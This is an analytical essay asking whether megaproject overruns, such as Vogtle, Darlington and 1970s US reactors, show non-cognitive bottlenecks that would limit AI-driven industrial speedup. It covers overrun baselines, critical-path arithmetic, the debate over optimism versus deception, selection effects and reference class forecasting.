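# Megaproject overruns as evidence about non-cognitive bottlenecks

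## The question, and four kinds of cause behind a late project

A megaproject is a very large project that usually costs a billion dollars or more and takes years to build, such as a nuclear power station, railway tunnel, airport, chip factory or government computer system. Most megaprojects finish late and over budget. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86 percent of the transport projects in its data cost more than estimated. New projects still overrun. According to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026), the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation will miss the planned date and cost of the first of four small reactors at Darlington. Canary Media's *Leading small modular nuclear reactor will be late and over budget* gives the initial budget as $7.7 billion and the target year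 as 2030. The Darlington unit is a first-of-a-kind plant, meaning the first built to its design. A later copy, built once the early problems are solved, is an nth-of-a-kind plant.

Projects like these employ a great many engineers, and some writers treat them as evidence about artificial intelligence. If so much trained intelligence could not deliver a power station on time, the thought goes, still more intelligence might not help much. Set out in full, the inference has four steps:

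1. Large projects usually run late and over budget.
2. The organisations that built them had ample engineering talent.
3. Something other than thinking must therefore limit how fast people can build.
4. AI that supplied unlimited planning and design would leave that limit in place, so industry would speed up less than people expect.

A non-cognitive bottleneck is a limit that more or better thinking alone would not lift. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the binding constraint on economic growth is the difficulty of getting things done in the material world, not a lack of cognitive ability, which humanity already has more of than ever before. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the issue as an open question in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air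 force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once the planes run out. Amodei asks what the equivalent of the planes is when intelligence is plentiful.

The answer matters because AI cannot expand industry unless someone builds new factories and power stations. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) count on a threefold gain in physical output from better-run organisations alone. If missing parts, slow permissions or unexplored ground hold up construction, a gain of that size will be hard to reach however good the plans are.

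### Where the inference is open to dispute

Few people dispute that large projects overrun, though researchers disagree about how much and against which estimate. The claim that these projects had ample engineering talent is much less certain. A project can employ many engineers and still begin construction before the design is finished, or set a schedule that builders can't meet. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took more than twice as long as estimated. *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (nuclear-news, 2026) summarises a study reporting that William Jacobs, the project's independent construction monitor, named the lack of a realistic, achievable schedule as one of the three primary sources of delay.

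Scheduling a reactor's construction is also still largely manual. Westinghouse, which designed the Vogtle reactors, told reporters in November 2025 that people spend months breaking the design down by hand into hundreds of thousands of construction tasks, then schedule those tasks by hand too (*Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?*, Nuclear News, 2025). Westinghouse was promoting an AI tool at the time and had reason to make the old method look bad, but an organisation can plainly have thousands of engineers and still do too little planning.

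The remaining steps also have gaps. Even if the talent was ample by present standards, far better planning might still have helped, just as better diagnosis can help a well-staffed hospital. And a shortage of parts may account for only half of a delay, with bad drawings accounting for the rest. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, in *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), denies that faster software would have prevented the overruns at Vogtle and at Hinkley Point C in England. Yet it lists thousands of design changes, rework, poor management of the workforce and a failure to notice problems before they spread among the things that went wrong, and much of that sounds like planning. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* cites the physics laboratory CERN, which spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider, as proof that anything involving people is slow. The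 example may support the opposite conclusion, since AI might shorten the work of writing a plan, unless the years went into getting people to agree.

### What an overrun measures

Cost overrun is the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that both figures must be in the local currency and at constant prices, which removes inflation, and that the baseline, the estimate used for comparison, must be consistent. Schedule overrun is the amount by which actual duration exceeds estimated duration.

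A large project has several estimates, so it has several overruns, one measured against each. Suppose a railway tunnel ends up costing $4.0 billion at constant prices.

| Baseline | Estimate | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline proposal | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 100% |
| Decision to build | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion | 60% |
| Signing of the main contract | $3.2 billion | $4.0 billion | 25% |

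The same tunnel and final bill give three overrun figures. If inflation is included, the bill is $4.8 billion and the overrun against the decision to build rises to 92 percent. The schedule overrun also depends on the starting point. A government might approve the tunnel expecting it to open in six years, then sign the contract two years later with the opening still six years away. If the tunnel opens ten years after approval, the overrun is 67 percent counted from approval (ten years instead of six) but 33 percent counted from the contract (eight years instead of six).

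Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the decision to build, to learn whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Their critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure from the contract estimate, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept as the right baseline for judging contractors. Either baseline is defensible, but comparing a figure measured from one with a figure measured from the other is misleading.

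An overrun is the gap between a forecast and a result, so it is a poor measure of how slowly a project was built. If the officials had forecast $4.0 billion and ten years from the start, the tunnel would have had no overrun, but trains would not have started running any sooner.

### Critical path, float and rework

To work out the shortest time a project can take, planners list its tasks and note which ones have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks, measured by total duration, is called the critical path, and its length is that shortest time. The textbook chapter *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* gives the calculation as E(j) = max{E(i) + D(i,j)}, where E(j) is the earliest time the project can reach point j and D(i,j) is the duration of the task leading there from an earlier point i. The formula means that a task can start only when the last of the tasks it depends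 on has finished.

An invented small power plant with six tasks shows how this works. Durations are in months.

| Task | Duration | Waits for | Earliest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the plant | 4 | nothing | 4 | 0 |
| B. Lay the foundations | 5 | A | 9 | 0 |
| C. Put up the building | 6 | B | 15 | 0 |
| D. Make the turbine | 9 | A | 13 | 2 |
| E. Lay the grid cable | 5 | A | 9 | 6 |
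| F. Install the turbine and test | 4 | C, D, E | 19 | 0 |

The longest chain of tasks, the critical path, runs through design, foundations, building and installation and takes 19 months. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, defines float as the time a task can slip before the finish date moves. The turbine has two months of float and the cable has six. Tasks on the critical path here have none, so each month of delay to one of them delays the project by a month.

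Speeding up a task off the critical path doesn't finish the project sooner. If a brilliant contractor lays the cable in one month instead of five, the plant still opens in month 19, because the cable would have been ready before the building anyway.

Shortening a task on the critical path also saves only a limited amount of time. If the builders put up the building in one month instead of six, the plant opens in month 17, two months early rather than five, because everyone now has to wait for the turbine. The critical path has changed, so GAO's *Critical Path Management* tells managers to recalculate it after every progress update.

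Rework is work that must be redone because it was wrong, it failed inspection or the design changed. Three months of rework on the foundations delays the plant to month 22, whereas the same amount on the cable adds cost but no delay.

The same plant gives a rough idea of how much time unlimited thinking could save. If design took no time, the plant would open in month 15 instead of month 19. If a mistake in the drawings had also caused the three months of rework on the foundations, instant and flawless design would move the opening from month 22 to month 15. Better thinking can save more time than the thinking itself takes, because it also prevents mistakes that would have to be fixed on site.

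The simplest version of the method ignores shortages of crews and equipment. According to the textbook, planners account for them by adding an artificial rule that one task must follow another. Suppose the power plant has only one digging crew for both the foundations and the cable. The plant still opens in month 19 if the crew starts with the foundations, but not until month 24 if it starts with the cable. Although the shortage is physical, the five-month difference comes entirely from the choice of order.

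### Four kinds of cause

A kitchen renovation can go wrong in all the ways that a reactor can.

A planning cause is poor design, scheduling, forecasting or coordination. For example, the owner books the tiler for Monday and the plumber, who needs to get behind the tiles, for Thursday.

An information cause is a fact that people could learn only by drilling, testing or building, as when the builder lifts the old floor and finds rotten joists. The economist Noah Smith, in a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, quotes the writer Clifford Sosin as arguing that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but produces no new facts. Fukuyama goes further, arguing that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave in real conditions, so designers will always have to try, fail and modify. That is probably too strong, since engineers already simulate a good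 deal, but how much of the remaining testing they could skip is an open question.

Next, the water has to go off for a day, and the neighbour who shares the pipe will not agree to a date. A delay has an incentive or authority cause when people gain by acting in ways that hold up the work, or when someone who must give permission does not. Fukuyama's example is a clean water system for a poor city. Engineers know what a good system looks like, but residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and the finance minister has other priorities.

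The last kind of cause is physical. A process may take a fixed time, as when new plaster has to dry before anyone can paint it, or there may be a shortage of workers, parts, factories or space.

How a delay is classified depends on how far back one traces its cause. A surveyor with a probe might have found the rotten joists in an hour, in which case the failure to send for one was bad planning. A low estimate is a planning cause if the estimator was sincerely too hopeful (optimism bias) and an incentive cause if the estimator deliberately lowered the figure to win approval (strategic misrepresentation), though the two can look identical from outside.

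A lack of practised skill can be a planning cause or a physical one. It is a planning cause if clear instructions would have been enough, and a physical cause, a shortage of trained people, if only practice would do. A welder, for instance, needs months of practice that no manual replaces. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of those mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, some of whom do not notice that they are using them. AI could in principle help with this kind of knowledge, and Smith imagines workers wearing cameras and sensors while AI looks for improvements in the recordings. But many of those improvements would fail, and the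 plant would have to try them to find out which.

### The test

The question for any late project is whether it would still have been late if design, scheduling and forecasting had been free, instant and excellent.

Excellent planners make the best use of the facts available at the time, and they know when to pay for another borehole. But they do not know what lies in undrilled ground, and they cannot sign a permit for an official or supply a welder when none is available. A better forecast that only predicts the true duration does not count as a gain, because it does not shorten the project.

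Often the answer will be "in part". In a Westinghouse demonstration described in Nuclear News, AI scheduled 345 tasks in one room of a reactor building while allowing for late deliveries and absent specialists. It cut the estimated cost from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million by moving the available crews to the most useful work each day. This did not replace the missing electricians, but it reduced the damage their absence caused. The savings are simulated and come from a seller's demonstration, and nobody has yet built the room that way.

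Overlapping delays are harder to judge. In the power plant example, a drawing error might force three months of rework on the foundations while the turbine arrives five months late from an overbooked factory. Either problem alone would push the opening from month 19 to month 22, and so would both together. Fixing only one would therefore still leave the plant three months late. Lawyers call this concurrent delay. CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in the US* describes it as two or more simultaneous delays, each of which would hold up the critical path by itself. In such a case, the test correctly shows that better planning alone would not have made the project faster, but that doesn't mean the planning was sound.

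The cause of a delay also affects who pays for it. Under the Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a contractor may get more time, and avoid damages for lateness, when an event for which the client carries the risk delays the critical path. When both sides were at fault, the contractor can recover its extra costs only if it separates those the client caused from those it caused itself. Each party therefore has a reason to blame the other, so an owner's or builder's account of a delay deserves less trust than one from an auditor or independent monitor with nothing to claim.

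## What thousands of projects show, and the dispute over why estimates are wrong

Much of what researchers know about overruns goes back to a sample of transport projects that Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning professor then at Aalborg University in Denmark, assembled with two colleagues. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 at a total cost of about $90 billion. Collecting the figures took four years because public accounts rarely record a project's full cost from approval to opening.

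The projects are not a random sample. The researchers considered all 343 projects for which they could get data and threw out 85. Of those, 27 had doubtful figures, 12 dated from before 1915, when price indices were unreliable, and 46 had overruns calculated before construction ended. The researchers thought the remaining sample probably understated overruns, since managers with embarrassing accounts have a reason to keep them private. Swedish road projects whose figures came from the national auditor did show larger overruns than the roads in the sample as a whole.

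They measured each overrun from the budget at the decision to build, with inflation removed.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the results spread around the mean. The 34 percent figure is rough because it comes from only 33 bridges and tunnels whose results varied widely, and it was not statistically different from the figure for rail or for roads. The difference between rail and roads was statistically significant. The average project cost about $349 million, so most were not megaprojects, and the study covered costs but not schedules.

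The researchers also tested whether estimates had improved over time and detected no trend. Estimates were about as far off at the end of the period as they had been 70 years earlier. This doesn't prove that there was no trend, and only 111 of the projects had a known decision date. But planners had spent heavily on better data and methods in those years, and if poor technique had been the main cause of the errors, some improvement should be visible.

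By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg's collection had grown to about 16,000 projects of more than 20 types from 136 countries. Only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent met both and also delivered the promised benefits. Nearly half kept to budget, compared with 14 percent in the older sample, presumably because the mix of projects is so different. Average performance ranges from terrible to almost perfect, depending on the type of project.

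| Project type | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Tunnels | 37% |
| Bridges | 26% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

A minority of software projects with enormous overruns greatly raise the mean for information technology, while solar farms, which repeat one small unit thousands of times, hardly overrun at all. Outsiders have trouble checking the numbers because many owners release their accounts only under non-disclosure agreements. The ranking also doesn't measure speed, so a reactor that costs 120 percent more than its approved budget may have taken six years to build or sixteen.

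### Optimism and deception

Flyvbjerg has given different weights at different times to optimism bias, which is sincere, and strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberate. In 2002 he and his co-authors favored deceit, largely by ruling out other explanations. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost, yet 86 percent of the estimates were too low. Mistakes due to inexperience should have shrunk over 70 years, but the errors had not. They rejected optimism because a whole profession could hardly fool itself for decades without noticing. The remaining explanation was deliberate underestimation by people who gain from a low figure. The researchers called this lying, though they conceded that they had not finally proved it.

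By 2009 Flyvbjerg was giving optimism a much larger role. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) treat optimism and deception as complementary explanations and admit that the two are often hard to tell apart.

The evidence for optimism comes mostly from psychology. In one set of experiments, psychology students gave a realistic date for finishing their thesis. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, although nobody was going to fund or cancel a thesis based on the prediction. People also anchor, meaning that they stay too close to the first number they see. Researchers gave estate agents booklets that described the same house and differed only in the listing price. The agents' valuations followed that price, but they insisted that it had not influenced them. On a building project, the plan is the anchor, so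 the contingency that managers add to the planned cost is too small.

Industrial firms also underestimate costs. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes and belonged to companies such as 3M, Du Pont and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. Companies spending their own money have less reason to deceive than a city bidding for a grant, so this is decent evidence that optimism contributes to low estimates. But managers also have some reason to understate costs, because they need to get their plants approved.

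The best evidence of deception is what planners have told interviewers. The American scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US urban transit projects, and repeatedly heard that they had "cooked" forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished line proved disappointing, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi later heard much the same in Britain, where one planner said that planners often know the real cost but that a high figure reduces the chance of national funding.

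Wachs studied few projects and called most of his evidence circumstantial. A planner whose forecast failed may also prefer to blame a superior. But people seldom volunteer that they falsified figures, so these confessions are harder to explain away than a statistical pattern.

Rail projects typically compete against one another for grants, while road agencies tend to receive their money in a block and have less need to make each road look good. In a study of traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects, respondents named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of error for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Incentives would produce this pattern, though the forecasts were of passengers and traffic rather than cost, and road builders also get more practice.

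### Scope, complexity and what counts as a cause

Many engineers find this insulting, and some think it is wrong. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack the 2002 paper's method, analysis and conclusions. They attribute overruns to changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. They also expect estimates to improve as information comes in, so they think measuring from an early baseline exaggerates the problem. For example, the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, upgraded streets, better pavements and new fences after the original plan, so its final cost was for a different and better railway than the one first planned.

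In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes and bad ground raise costs. But they argue that planners know this too, because it happens on project after project, so the budgets' repeated failure to include it needs explaining. They call scope change a cause of overrun and human bias the root cause. In the Blue Line's case, they would ask why nobody had budgeted for safe crossings from the start. Flyvbjerg had argued in 2002 that promoters often leave such items out on purpose and add them one at a time once the project is secure.

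The reply also cites Love's own data against him. He had earlier studied 58 Australian transport projects, and 55 of them cost more than the contract estimate, a later baseline that should have made the overruns look smaller. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited a more favorable study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. Its researchers found overruns on 65 percent of the 51 projects they collected data on themselves, but on only 34 percent of those in a consultancy's much larger database, from which they had removed 56 extreme cases. Because the figures depend on choices like these, any single percentage for how often projects overrun deserves some suspicion, whoever produced it.

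The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting a task to go well even when similar tasks have gone badly. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for it rests on methodological artefacts, and they attribute the idea's popularity to a "compulsion to theorize".

Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the better case on why estimates are too low. Even though planners can't know which tunnels will hit bad rock, they can know that some will and allow for it. But the two camps are partly explaining different things. If a tunnelling machine hits bad rock and loses a year, bias explains why the schedule had no spare year, but the rock caused the delay itself. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo write in their 2009 article that they are trying only to explain why forecasts are too hopeful, not to show how to carry out complex projects more efficiently.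 Someone who wants to know how much AI could speed up construction has to study what slows the work itself, such as bad rock.

### How honest estimates can still produce overruns

Systematic overruns can arise without deceit, optimism or changes of scope. Suppose five tunnels would each cost $3.0 billion, and honest but fallible engineers estimate them at $2.4, $2.7, $3.0, $3.3 and $3.6 billion, which is correct on average. The government can afford two and picks the two that look cheapest. It expects to pay $5.1 billion but pays $6.0 billion, an overrun of 18 percent. The overestimates that would have offset this overrun were for tunnels it did not build.

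Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens under very general conditions. They assume that the predicted payoff Y matches the true payoff X on average across all candidate projects, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If the predictions have any influence on which projects go ahead, then E(Y − X | chosen) > 0, meaning that the chosen projects pay off less than predicted on average. This shortfall grows as selection gets stricter. In auctions, economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item was worth.

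Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether the effect could be large by simulating the selection of projects from 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010 to 2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefit to cost. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced an average cost overrun of about 15 percent, and errors of 50 percent produced an overrun of about 30 percent. When the errors were 40 percent and only one candidate in ten was selected, the overrun was almost 40 percent. Average overruns in 21 published studies range from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could account for overruns of that size.

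This means lopsided errors alone don't show that promoters lied. It also weakens the argument that 70 years without improvement points to lying, because selection continues for as long as governments choose among uncertain proposals. Rail's overruns are larger than those of roads, but this is ambiguous too. Competition for grants gives promoters a reason to lie and also makes selection stricter, and either would give rail the larger overruns. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from interviews, and Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, not his conclusion.

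A weakness of their own argument is that they had to assume the size of the errors, because measuring it would require knowing what the rejected projects would have cost. But they derive a prediction that researchers could test on finished projects alone. Under simple assumptions, the better a project really was, the smaller its forecast error should be.

Selection also fits none of the four kinds of cause behind a late project, because it does not delay a project or change what either of the two tunnels costs.

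### Reference class forecasting

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a remedy for optimistic estimates that requires little of the estimator. Planners normally take what psychologists call the inside view, breaking the project into parts, estimating the cost of each and adding them up. Reference class forecasting takes the outside view, which ignores the parts. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes it, the forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

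For the railway tunnel that a government approved at $2.5 billion, the forecaster finds ten comparable tunnels and lists their overruns, measured from the decision to build, in ascending order: −5, 0, 10, 15, 24, 32, 40, 60, 84 and 140 percent. These ten tunnels are invented, and a real forecast would need more. The government then decides how much risk of another overrun it will accept.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Past tunnels the uplift would have covered | Uplift | Budget |
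|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 24% | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | 8 of 10 | 60% | $4.0 billion |
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 84% | $4.6 billion |

The uplift is the percentage added to the planners' own estimate. A government paying for a single tunnel might choose the second row. One with fifty projects could use the mean, here 40 percent, and let projects that come in under the uplifted budget offset those that exceed it. The mean is well above the 24 percent in the first row because the two worst tunnels pull it up, and real distributions for large projects have the same long tail. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the planners' best guess towards the average of the class and widens their range of outcomes to match that of the class.

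Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, basing its figures for roads on 172 finished projects. A road estimate needed an uplift of 15 percent if the funder accepted an even chance of overrun, and 32 percent if it accepted a one-in-five chance. For rail, the uplift at even odds was 40 percent, so a railway estimated at £1 billion was budgeted at £1.4 billion. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have used the method.

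Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call it a gross oversimplification to assume that a project resembles past ones and add a lump sum for everything uncertain. The uplift does depend heavily on which past projects are included. Leaving out the two worst tunnels above would cut the mean uplift from 40 to 22 percent. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that adding the same uplift to every project leaves the projects' ranking unchanged, so the government builds the same things as before. It at least knows roughly what they will cost in total, and it may choose better if road and rail have different uplifts. Requiring a higher ratio of benefit to cost instead makes selection stricter and the disappointment larger.

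By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues had counted a dozen independent evaluations that found the method more accurate than its rivals, and they cited eight works in support. They quote one in which Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method on real construction projects and found that it performed best for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also prepare such forecasts for clients, so their summary is not neutral, but the critics do not appear to have produced a method that performs better.

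Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite the Edinburgh tram as a failure of reference class forecasting because it cost more than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the forecast allowed a one-in-five chance of such an overrun, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates anyway. Settling the dispute would require checking, across many such forecasts rather than one, whether costs exceeded them about as often as the stated odds implied.

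### A better forecast and a faster build

The tunnel in the worked example cost $4.0 billion, exactly the budget that would have left a one-in-five risk of overrun. Adding that uplift to the original estimate would have eliminated the overrun, but the line would not have opened any sooner.

The Sydney Opera House shows how much of an overrun can come from the estimate. It cost 102 million Australian dollars against a published budget of seven million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. According to Kim Utzon, the architect's son, the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, and the real overrun was only about 100 percent. He is defending his father and so isn't neutral, but if he is even roughly right, most of the reported overrun comes from a budget understated for an election campaign, and only the rest can be evidence of how hard the opera house was to build.

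Sometimes a bad estimate does slow the work. Joe Cahill, the state premier who wanted the Sydney Opera House, told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop it, and construction began in 1959 before the drawings or the funding were complete. The building opened ten years late. An honest budget might have meant a later start and a quicker build, or no opera house. Delay can also spread between projects. When Germany's electronic toll system for lorries failed to start on time in 2003, the government lost so much revenue that it put all new road projects on hold.

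Some forecasters told Wachs that they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied in 2002 that false estimates waste more than they save, since they let weak projects crowd out better ones. That is a good argument about which projects to build, but it doesn't settle whether contractors work faster or more cheaply under a budget that everyone knows is padded.

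### What each explanation means for AI forecasters

If optimism is the main problem, a remedy already exists and requires little intelligence, as the arithmetic for the tunnel shows. AI could still reduce the work involved and improve the results. Flyvbjerg's team needed four years to assemble 258 usable projects. Software that reads old accounts could build larger and more closely matched reference classes, if owners release the accounts. An AI that instead estimates a project's cost part by part from the drawings is taking the inside view, and it could repeat the planners' mistake in finer detail unless someone checks its totals against what similar projects cost.

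AI forecasting is less likely to help when estimates are wrong because of deception. A promoter who hides the true cost already knows it, so doesn't need a machine to work it out. The machine could be useful to those who depend on promoters for information, such as finance ministries, by giving them a cheap second opinion if they want one. Britain paired its uplifts with a proposal that local authorities pay at least half of any cost increase within a set allowance and all of any increase beyond it. This would give authorities a financial reason not to submit low estimates, which an AI forecaster does not do by itself.

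In Eliasson and Fosgerau's account, AI would reduce overruns by making estimates less noisy. Cutting estimation errors from 50 to 30 percent in their Swedish simulation roughly halved the average overrun. Governments would also pick somewhat better projects, but each would take as long to build as before.

Only the technical explanation closely links better forecasting to faster building. If an AI understands a design well enough to predict that a pipe will run into a steel beam, someone can move the pipe before the steel arrives. That avoids weeks of rework and also improves the estimate. But predicting that one tunnel in five will meet bad rock saves no time on site until somebody drills to find out which one.

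## American reactors of the 1970s and 1980s: rules that changed during construction

Safety rules for American reactors changed repeatedly while utilities were building the plants. The economist Lucas Davis counts 54 reactors in operation and 197 on order by 1974. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered in the later 1970s, and they abandoned dozens of others partway through construction. The physicist Bernard Cohen, whose chapter reappears in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), attributes the cancellations to soaring costs rather than fear of accidents, and he traces much of the cost increase to changing rules. If he is right, many of the delays had an authority cause, which better engineers could have eased but not removed.

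### A permit to build, then a licence to operate

American utilities needed two approvals for a reactor. The federal regulator (since 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) first granted a construction permit after reviewing a preliminary design. Years later, with the plant nearly complete, the utility applied for an operating licence and had to show that the final design was safe. Builders could therefore pour concrete before engineers had worked out where all the pipes and cables would go. Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt (2010), in *The impact of regulatory licensing processes*, argue that this arrangement helped make possible "regulatory ratcheting", the repeated tightening of requirements, including for plants already under construction.

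Fire protection rules became stricter after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged cables belonging to safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC later required plants to separate such cables by distance or by fire-resistant barriers.

In a half-built plant, electricians may have already run both sets of cables through one room. Engineers must then find every such place and draw new routes. Crews pull out installed cable, cut new openings in the walls and move any pipes that are in the way. Meanwhile, the people due to test the cables have nothing to test, and the utility must either pay them to wait or let them go and hope to rehire them.

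Delay also exposes a plant to more new rules. Suppose a reactor would take five years to build under fixed rules, but one major new rule arrives each year and adds six months to the critical path. After five years the builders are two and a half years behind, and more rules arrive while they catch up. If T₀ is the duration under fixed rules, r the number of new rules per year and d the delay from each in years, the total is T = T₀ / (1 − rd), which is ten years in this example. Real rules arrive less regularly, and many delay only work that has slack in the schedule, but a project that takes longer is still exposed to more of them.

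### How far the estimates were out

The US Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* is the best collection of figures from the period. It covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The costs below are averages in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest. Engineers call this the overnight cost because it is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight.

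| Construction began | Reactors | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Estimated months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The estimates date from the start of construction. The last two rows understate the overruns because the agency left out the slowest plants, which were still far from complete, and counted eight others as finished when they were only about 90 percent built. Utilities remained too optimistic until late in construction. When the reactors begun in 1968 and 1969 were 90 percent complete, the utilities still expected them to take 91 months in total, but they took 107.

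Vogtle 1 and 2, the older pair of reactors at the Georgia site, had a far worse overrun than average. *Southern Company's Troubled Vogtle Nuclear Project* (Schlissel 2022) gives an initial estimate of $660 million and a final cost of $8.8 billion when they came online in 1987 and 1989. The comparison appears to include the high inflation of those years, so the thirteenfold increase exaggerates the extra work. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s but now supports it, blames the owner, Georgia Power. His *Nuclear Power* (2026) describes a new paper, written with James Boucher, that portrays the company as an incompetent manager. One plant cannot show whether the rules or the managers did more harm, because both affected it.

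### Attempts to measure the effect of the rules

Coal plants are a useful comparison because utilities built them in the same years and faced much the same wages, inflation and interest rates. *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) summarises a comparison from Komanoff's 1981 book, based on the costs of completed plants. Reactors cost about 1.05 times as much to build as coal plants in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978, even though coal plants had by then added expensive pollution controls. He predicted a ratio of between 1.75 and 2.65 for reactors finished in the mid to late 1980s. By 1985 the ratio for the decade's new plants was averaging between 2.0 and 2.5.

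The rules multiplied over the same period. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that Komanoff counted 21 regulatory guides on design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The coal comparison makes general inflation an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of regulation from other things that affected only reactors, such as their greater complexity. The count also gives a trivial guide the same weight as one that forces builders to tear out a wall. Komanoff blamed both tighter rules and managers who failed to cope with them.

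The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the effect of new rules from that of the industry's growing experience, but could not do so statistically because both increased year after year. It instead used the date construction began as a proxy for both. With other factors held constant, reactors begun a year later had overnight costs about 9 percent higher. A 1 percent longer construction period was associated with 1.2 percent higher overnight costs, but the agency warned that construction time was itself a proxy for design changes, rework and low productivity, which it could not measure.

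Cohen used physical quantities instead. By his account, tighter rules during the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. Even increases this large don't come close to explaining why overnight costs in the table more than tripled. Either builders were paying for something other than materials, or they were installing materials much less efficiently.

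*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found evidence that both regulation and poor management raised costs. It divided the US Department of Energy's cost accounts for one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. That figure does not measure the effect of regulation, because spending on supervisors' wages can rise when inspectors demand more paperwork or when a badly run job drags on. The department's own 1988 explanation included both new rules and drawings that reached builders too late.

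The researchers then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that encloses the reactor. In simplified form, the direct cost of each material is V × (p + w/v), where V is the volume installed, p the price per cubic metre, w the hourly wage and v the volume installed per hour of labour. The building's dimensions did not change between 1976 and 1987, but v fell by 40 percent for steel and by 50 percent for concrete, which doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre of concrete at a given wage.

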